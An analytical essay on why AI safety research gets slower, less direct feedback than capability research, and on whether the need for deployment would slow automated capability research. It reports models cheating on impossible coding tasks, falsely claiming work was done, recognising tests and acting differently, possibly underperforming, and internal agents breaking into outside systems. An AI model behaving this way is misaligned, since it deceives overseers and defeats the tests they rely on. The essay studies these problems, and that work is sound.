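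Researchers can't measure that probability directly, so they study proxies such as tests of honesty, signals inside the model, and experiments on weaker models. Somebody must then judge how much evidence each result provides about the new model. Bowkis and colleagues expect human judgement to be systematically flawed on such questions. If people reward agents for convincing answers, training will remove only the mistakes that reviewers notice.

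Combining the evidence is also difficult because different studies can share the same mistake. Suppose a developer has ten studies, each with a 30% chance of missing a hidden goal. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is

0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.000006, or about 1 in 170,000

Now suppose all ten studies rely on one theory of how agents behave, the theory has a 5% chance of being wrong, and none of the studies can detect the goal if the theory is wrong. The chance that all ten miss the goal is then just over 5%, more than 8,000 times as high. Another ten studies based on the same theory would barely reduce that chance.

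In this example, running more experiments does not correct the error, however quickly they finish. A developer would need a study that doesn't depend on the theory, or a way to test the theory itself. AI agents could make the problem worse, since copies of one model have the same training and may share blind spots. The agents also produce more research than people can carefully read.

Human research has the same weaknesses, as Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, without good evidence, that light travelled through a substance called the aether. Later experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity corrected them. Their mistake lasted for decades without causing serious harm. But a developer that wrongly concludes a powerful model is safe may deploy it before anyone finds the error.

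Correlated evidence is already a practical concern. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of the document Anthropic published about that model, points out that the AI systems used to evaluate it came largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The critique argues that some of the system card's conclusions are more confident than the methods justify, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

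The experiments by Wen's and Chen's teams partly answer this worry, because a score calculated from known answers does not depend on a reviewer's opinion. The researchers caught unexpected cheating in both cases. But they knew what success looked like, and Bowkis and colleagues are concerned about tasks where nobody does. Anthropic itself calls weak-to-strong supervision unusually well suited to automation and says most alignment problems are not nearly as neat.

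Anthropic hopes that progress on easy-to-check problems will help with hard-to-check ones. If agents discover a general way to train strong models with weak supervision, people could use it to train agents on research tasks that are hard to judge, such as planning a project. Bowkis and colleagues argue that any such plan faces a difficulty, because someone must be able to check the hard tasks to find out whether skills learned on the easy ones carry over.

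They suggest two partial ways round this. Researchers could test a method on tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't, and see whether it helps the non-experts reach the right answer. They could also give agents research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended, so the correct conclusions are known but the agents haven't seen them. Both would give fairly quick feedback on judgement, but wouldn't show whether people can check work that is beyond every human expert.

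### Learning from present models

Bowkis and colleagues think that researchers can currently test alignment methods reliably only on models weaker than people. Misbehaviour in these models is often easy to catch because they write down their intentions or deceive in obvious ways. Bowkis and colleagues cite a system card, a developer's report on a new model, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of a set of impossible coding tasks. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a task in 29% of samples.

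Those figures measure actual behaviour, so they are direct evidence about these two models. They are also quick to collect, since a developer can run the same impossible tasks on each new version. But they are only indirect evidence about a later model that might cheat in ways the testers don't recognise.

Developers also observe their models at work before releasing them. Anthropic bases its alignment assessments on reports from pilot users, automated monitoring of its own staff's use, a review of training data and automated audits. Monitoring staff use can reveal behavior over hours of real work that a short audit may miss.

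The audits let a developer compare one model with the next, much as a capability benchmark does. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 did better on a range of alignment evaluations than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. Researchers can try to improve these results from version to version, but their value depends on whether the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

### When models recognise a test

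A model that can tell a test from real use might behave well only in the test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell the difference. The researchers collected 413 records of models taking tests and 333 of models working for real users. Each of the 12 models read the records and answered up to five yes-or-no questions about whether each one came from a test. A record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

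The researchers summarise accuracy with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5, and telling the two apart perfectly gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. For each of the three companies with closed models, the newest model did best in its family.

Some of this accuracy may come from superficial differences. Chats made up 76% of the tests but only 56% of the real conversations, and the rest were longer sessions in which an agent used tools. A model that labelled every chat a test and every agent session real would score

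(0.76 + 0.44) ÷ 2 = 0.60

That is well below the scores the models achieved, so they must have used other clues as well. Every model also tended to see conversations written by Claude models as more realistic. Which model wrote a conversation explained about 11% of the variation in scores, and the researchers adjusted their results for this.

This shows that models can recognise tests when asked to, but not that they think about it unprompted. Li and colleagues cite evidence that some do. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of the runs in one set of tests for scheming. During the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of cases in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80%. Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model often showed awareness of being tested but did not always say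 so.

Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on that model's system card, describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with test awareness. The model then cooperated modestly more with misuse and harmful instructions, while results on most other evaluations changed little. Anthropic gives two possible explanations. The model may behave worse in real use than in tests, or considering whether a request is a test may be part of how it detects misuse, in which case it would also consider this with real users.

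Other researchers have found that test awareness takes several forms. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which form was measured. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that different ways of thinking about being tested affect models' behaviour differently, so reducing the total amount of such thinking is an unreliable goal.

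A simple formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model misbehaves in real use at rate p, and in a share a of tests it recognises the test and behaves perfectly. Then

measured rate = (1 − a) × p

If p is 1 in 1,000 and a is 90%, the failure rate in tests will be 1 in 10,000. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 30,000 tests instead of 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and would then underestimate the true rate tenfold. If a is 100%, no number of tests will reveal the problem. Tests can also overestimate the rate, because a model may behave badly in a simulation when it concludes that its actions there have no consequences.

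Capability researchers have the same problem. Cursor's Federico Cassano told Sequoia Capital that a model that recognises it is in a simulation may try tricks it has learned will earn a higher reward there. Models may also deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous abilities. In both cases, the score no longer predicts how the model will behave in use.

Cursor can check its simulations with an A/B test. If the new model is worse than it was in simulation, the company loses some goodwill and restores the old version. Safety researchers can also use A/B tests to measure sycophancy or needless refusals. But nobody should use customers to find out whether a model that behaved well in tests would help a terrorist build a weapon or sabotage its developer's security. For those behaviours, researchers have to make the tests more realistic, look inside the model for signs that it knows it is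 being tested, and accept that some doubt will remain.

### What faster tests would change

Slow feedback will probably become a bigger problem for safety research. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures may appear only when agents work for days, so researchers would need many long runs to observe them reliably. They expect that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, where they think feedback is easier to get.

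In their own experiment, five agents trying 150 methods between them need 30 rounds. If each round took three days, the work would take 90 days instead of two. With enough computing power, the researchers could test all 150 methods at once and finish in three days, but the agents could not learn from earlier results. Such learning seems to matter, because in the sycophancy experiment the agents closed 23.3% of the gap when they could read one another's findings and 17.1% when they could not, though each figure comes from a single run.

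Capability researchers have the same problem when they try to improve agents on tasks that take days or weeks. Chen and colleagues suggest training models to predict which experiments will work, so that researchers run only the most promising ones. Such a model could speed up both kinds of research. There is no obvious reason long tasks should slow safety research more, except that safety researchers may need more runs to observe rarer failures.

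The directness of feedback and the consequences of failure are harder to deal with. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay pointed out that developers can ultimately judge capability by revenue, and later perhaps by the world's output of chips and electricity, while assessing alignment depends on human judgement, which may be wrong. Revenue arrives late, but a company that spends a year improving the wrong benchmark will eventually notice that customers aren't paying, and can change course.

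The commenter's contrast is too sharp for current models, whose misbehaviour often shows up in logs, complaints and break-ins. It is much more plausible for a system that could do irreversible harm the first time it misbehaves. Delay is not the only obstacle with such a system, because testing it for longer before release would not help if it recognised every test and never failed one.

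## Would the need for deployment slow automated capability research?

AI companies increasingly use AI systems to do the research that produces the next generation. If each generation does this work better than the last, progress could speed up a great deal, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. This could happen largely in private. But if the research depended on feedback from customers, it could go only as fast as customers used each new model and reacted to the results.

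### Skills that need practice

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that most of the abilities people expect from automated capability research depend on customers. The title combines Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it, with the singularity, or runaway technological progress. Reed accepts that AI systems may fully automate AI research, but doubts that they would then quickly produce superintelligence, meaning AI that outdoes people in nearly every field, without being deployed outside the data centre.

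Reed begins with the uneven abilities of current models. A model could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam, yet be far from able to practise law and still lose at tic-tac-toe. He concludes that models become good at what they have practised, and that developers add skills one at a time. Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments, describes one engineer spending a week on an environment that corrects a single failure in a leading model. Reed thinks that if practice in one environment carried over widely to other tasks, AI companies would have demonstrated it by now.

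Reed also says that models have little to practise on for most jobs. The internet holds plenty of advice on running a business or winning a board game, but few step-by-step records of people doing these things. He compares training on such advice to teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games. Code is an exception because the text of a program is the work itself. Reed guesses that without the internet, models would have needed tens of billions of hours of human labour to learn to code as they do now, and he thinks most occupations lack a comparable source of training data.

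Researchers might respond by improving sample efficiency, which is how much a model learns from a given amount of data. Reed answers that this can't help where the relevant data doesn't exist. He also doesn't expect simulations to replace the missing data, because AI researchers in a data centre couldn't check whether practice in a simulated job had made a model better at the real one. He cites METR's finding that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written fixes that pass automatic tests.

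Reed also makes a more speculative argument, which he associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek. People reveal what they want through their choices, so some of the facts a simulator would need, such as whether a new restaurant will fill its tables, don't exist until somebody offers the product.

The Hayekian argument also applies to human founders, who don't know whether customers will come until they open the restaurant. It is therefore a reason to expect an AI system to make mistakes in a new market, but not to expect it to learn more slowly than a human newcomer. Reed's point about checking has better support, since scores have overstated usefulness even in software, where tests are unusually good.

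### Adoption as a speed limit

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Both improved by repeatedly acting, collecting data and learning from it. They argue that the cars took more than two decades to develop because their makers couldn't safely put large numbers of half-trained cars on the road, so each round could be only somewhat bigger than the one before.

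Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays wherever errors are costly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides drawn from the same work, Narayanan summarises the argument as "Adoption puts a speed limit on innovation." Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so developers may have to repeat the loop in each industry and, for complex work, in each company. Privacy concerns limit what customers will share. Learning something new about drugs or economic policy may require experiments on people, which societies limit for good reason.

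One of their medical examples shows how far offline evaluation can mislead. Epic, a hospital software company, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests it was partly copying a doctor's diagnosis.

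Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is narrower than Reed's. It concerns products and their effects on society, so they think it would hold even if progress in AI methods became arbitrarily fast. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they argue that AI systems can't overcome obstacles in the outside world by improving their own technical design. A company could therefore make rapid progress in private without proving them wrong. Reed, by contrast, claims that such progress would not amount to general ability.

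The history of self-driving cars also reflects how poorly the systems of the time learned from experience. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, many orders of magnitude less than Waymo needed for its self-driving cars. A system that learned as efficiently as the teenager would not need two decades of gradually larger trials.

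### Transferring the ability to learn

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, relies on this possibility in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). He separates three kinds of shortage. A developer may lack quantity (more examples like those it already has), quality (better examples of the same skills) or coverage (examples of skills that its data doesn't include at all). Reed's argument is mostly about coverage. Davidson then considers shortages in three phases of progress:

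| Phase | What could run short | Davidson's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems catch up with people at AI research | data of all three kinds, including examples of good research judgement | possibly a significant delay |
| AI systems speed up AI research inside a data centre | data better than the best human work, and material on newly invented techniques | a slowdown, probably by less than a factor of two |
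| AI systems learn other jobs across the economy | records of people doing those jobs | most work automated within about a year in competitive industries |

He calls the middle phase a software intelligence explosion, because better software would drive it while computing power grew only slowly.

Davidson mainly argues that a training method transfers to new domains much better than the models it produces. A neural network trained on chess is bad at Go, but AlphaZero's learning method mastered both games. Engineers designed the transformer for text, but it also works for images, sound and controlling robots. Human brains evolved among hunters but can learn string theory. So a data centre's AI researchers could prepare for law without records of legal work. They would need to find a method that learns as efficiently as a person does, and could then apply it to a modest amount of legal data.

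Collecting that data could be quick. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, they would produce about 333 years of experience. Davidson admits that companies may refuse to hand over the knowledge that sets them apart from competitors. He expects many to accept exclusive deals, in which the AI company trains a model on a firm's data and lets only that firm use it. Distrust, employee resistance and legal barriers could delay such deals, but he thinks a company that refused would struggle once a competitor had agreed.

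Reed had already considered the possibility of a superb learning method, and asked how isolated researchers could tell a good method from a bad one without varied real problems to try it on. Davidson proposes developing methods on some digital tasks, such as mathematics and coding, then testing them on very different ones, such as video games, accounting software and government computer systems, and on a few real-world jobs. Wen and colleagues recommended a similar precaution.

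Such tests would be informative, but software can score most of the digital tasks soon after the attempt, which could hide a weakness. A method that learns well from quick, clear scores might learn badly in a job where success is vague and takes a year to appear. Davidson's examples have a similar limitation. Chess and Go both end with an undisputed result, and although the transformer works on images and sound, developers had to train it on enormous amounts of each. People are the only existing learners who manage with little data in messy jobs, which proves that such learning is possible but not that AI researchers would soon find a method for it.

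### Slower, but still accelerating

Davidson expects shortages of writing about new techniques and of high-quality training data to slow the middle phase. Today's models know current techniques from millions of human-written posts and billions of lines of code. When AI researchers invent a technique, nobody will have written tutorials about it, and models that learn inefficiently will use it badly at first. Making up for this takes extra work, which he calls a paradigm tax. Developers now improve data quality largely by drawing on human experts, but to train a model that is better than the experts, AI systems would have to produce better examples than any person could.

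He thinks these delays would make each step take longer but wouldn't change whether each step is shorter than the one before. Suppose each generation of models takes two thirds as long to develop as the previous one, starting at 12 months. The table compares those times with the times under a shortage that always adds 50%, and under one that worsens, multiplying the time by 1.5 for the first generation, 1.5² for the next, and so on.

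| Generation | No shortage | Always 50% longer | Shortage grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| 2 | 8 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| 3 | 5.3 months | 8 months | 18 months |
| 4 | 3.6 months | 5.3 months | 18 months |

Progress still accelerates if the handicap stays constant, but the acceleration disappears if the handicap grows. Davidson argues that the handicap would be roughly the same at every stage, and that better learning methods would eventually remove the paradigm tax. That is plausible, but the conclusion depends on it and nobody has measured it.

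He also concedes that the need for training data may significantly delay the automation of AI research. Reinforcement learning still seems to generalise only to a limited extent, so developers may have to build training data for most parts of a researcher's job. He thinks a separate obstacle could very plausibly prevent the explosion altogether. If many improvements to algorithms help only when developers also train with more computing power, progress could stall while the supply of chips grows slowly.

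In an interview with Transformer, Reed listed research skills that people acquire only through experience, including judging which experiments are worth running, coordinating dozens of research projects and operating vast computing clusters. Even if every employee of the chip maker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, he suspects that developers would need months of recordings, that the first attempt would fail, and that such obstacles would add several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds RL environments for leading AI companies, told Transformer that the supply of human experts already limits the work, because only a limited number of people are excellent at breaking AI systems. He warned that developers who hurry will "just produce slop".

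### The laboratory as its own customer

Running AI experiments poses a different problem for an AI developer than making chips at TSMC, because the experiments already happen in the developer's own offices. Davidson notes that AI companies have unrestricted access to AI research as a real workplace, so they can study exactly where a model fails. Reed concedes much of this in a footnote, where he grants that Anthropic benefits from being its own customer for coding and for some marketing, communications and legal work.

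A laboratory can collect feedback from its own staff much faster on kinds of work that many of them use a model for. If 1,000 technical staff each ran ten sessions a day, split evenly between two versions of a model, the laboratory would take about a day and a half to collect 7,700 sessions per version, the number that sufficed in the example of Cursor's A/B test. Twenty company lawyers working at the same rate would need 77 days, and a lawyer may not learn whether the advice was sound until a dispute arises.

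Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes how a company can turn its own work into measurements. One measurement is the share of Claude Code sessions in which the model succeeded without correction. On the most open-ended tasks, this share reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model decides which sessions count as successes, so the figure may be too high, but it comes from work that people actually wanted done.

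Anthropic also tested research judgement, the skill that Davidson thinks developers lack data for. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed models the record up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the researcher or the model had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

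Those percentages overstate the models' judgement, because Anthropic chose moments when the human had chosen badly. On 127 moments when the researcher's choice was already strong, the models' suggestions beat it only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is more meaningful, since each model faced the same moments. The test shows that a company can build a benchmark for judgement from its staff's ordinary work, without waiting for feedback from customers.

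But the test covers only the next step in a session that lasts hours or days. Choosing a problem to spend a year on is harder to score, and Anthropic says large gaps remain between Claude and people in choosing goals. Staff use can also miss faults, as it did with Claude Code.

Models have improved much faster on tasks with a clear goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that these are not real-world training speedups, because they depend on how inefficient the starting code is.

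Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and that human review of code has become a bottleneck. METR used benchmark scores to estimate a nearly twofold speed-up, which is also far below the increase in code. Internal use gives the company fast feedback on coding, but it has not made AI research as a whole eight times faster.

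According to Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, it is unclear which tasks models will master next beyond coding and operating a computer through typed commands. AI companies could get the feedback they lack by hiring experts, or even by running businesses. Reed imagines Anthropic building factories and paying workers to wear cameras and motion sensors. He points out that this would also take time and a lot of money, so progress would still depend on the outside world.

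### Can AI research accelerate alone?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates narrow abilities, which help with AI research, from broad abilities, which matter to the rest of the economy. In its model, better algorithms produce more capable AI models, which then help find better algorithms. Only narrow abilities are part of this loop, so AI research could accelerate while progress in law or management did not, perhaps because developers lacked data for those fields.

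They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without additional researchers or computing power. Measuring capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, their condition is

return to research × research gain per point × points gained from better algorithms > 1

They estimate the return to research at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. The last factor is about 6.5, the number of points a model gains when algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient. The condition then becomes

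research gain per point > 1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15

So a model that scores one point higher would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. Anthropic's staff estimated in spring 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive, which gives

ln 4 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.09

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, yet even that figure gives a result below the threshold. They add that the gain per point is probably rising. If the best internal model in October scored 10 points above Opus 4.8, the staff's twelvefold estimate for it gives ln 12 ÷ 26 ≈ 0.10, which is still too low. If it scored no higher than Opus 4.8, the result would be about 0.155, right at the threshold. The staff's estimates are weak evidence, and the other two factors are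 also uncertain.

Poor feedback could also limit acceleration inside the laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with improvements that are easy to verify, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new model designs, which are hard to test. Suppose two necessary processes each use half of the computing, and AI researchers make one of them ten times as efficient. Total computing falls to 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of its original level, so overall efficiency rises by a factor of about 1.8. Even if that process needed no computing at all, overall efficiency would only double. Progress would therefore speed up and then slow again unless AI also improved the other process, which is harder to test.

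Cunningham and colleagues agree with Reed that narrow acceleration is more likely than broad acceleration in the near term. Their model adds a loop through the economy, in which more capable AI increases output, which pays for more computing and generates more data. This loop includes the deployment feedback that Reed considers essential, and they expect it to be slower than the loop inside the laboratory. They also leave open the route that Davidson describes. A narrow system used to raise benchmark scores might discover a much more efficient way of learning, which its developer could then use to gain broad abilities quickly.

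### Which abilities would have to wait?

The evidence suggests that the need for deployment would slow some kinds of capability research much more than others, so safety researchers may not gain the extra time that a general slowdown would give them. Running a hospital or winning customers requires people outside the company, but writing code, designing training methods and breaking into computers do not. For example, software can check immediately whether an agent has gained access to a server, and a developer can build as many practice servers as it wants.

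Some of the abilities that depend least on customers are among the more dangerous. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal in 2026 were internal, and they learned to do it without help from customers. Skills such as persuading large numbers of people or managing an organisation are harder to practise in private, so the need for deployment might delay dangers that depend on them. But a system that could improve its successors and get past its developer's security might be hard to control even without those skills.

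Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that AI's risks arise mainly from deployment, not development, so the speed of progress in methods matters less. The break-ins show that this argument holds only if "deployment" includes a company's own tests and internal use. Reed suggests that policymakers' growing attention to internal deployment may be misplaced because the important progress will happen in the open, but that follows only if systems need broad abilities to be dangerous.

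Keeping the best models private would also hurt safety research more than capability research. Capability researchers would still have colleagues using the models for coding and experiments every day. Safety researchers would still have the logs and could monitor staff, but they would lose complaints from the public, tests by independent researchers and reports from people unlike the company's engineers. A company whose staff use a model mainly to write code would learn little about how it responds to someone in a mental health crisis.

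If Reed is right about broad abilities, safety researchers would have a better chance to study a system's mistakes in those areas. The system would have to spend years practising in law firms and clinics, so it would make mistakes there while it was still limited, and people would have reason to report them. In Davidson's version, most of the progress happens before the system enters those workplaces, and it then learns the work in about a year, so safety researchers would have much less time to study its mistakes before companies depended on it. He estimates that data shortages could as much as double the length of the private phase, but this would help only if safety researchers could use the extra months to test the systems as they improved.

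The need for customers may not slow the most dangerous abilities, so developers would have to slow those deliberately. Anthropic says it would be good to have the option of slowing or pausing development so that alignment research can keep up. It expects it would slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but notes that companies can hide training runs far more easily than governments can hide missile silos.
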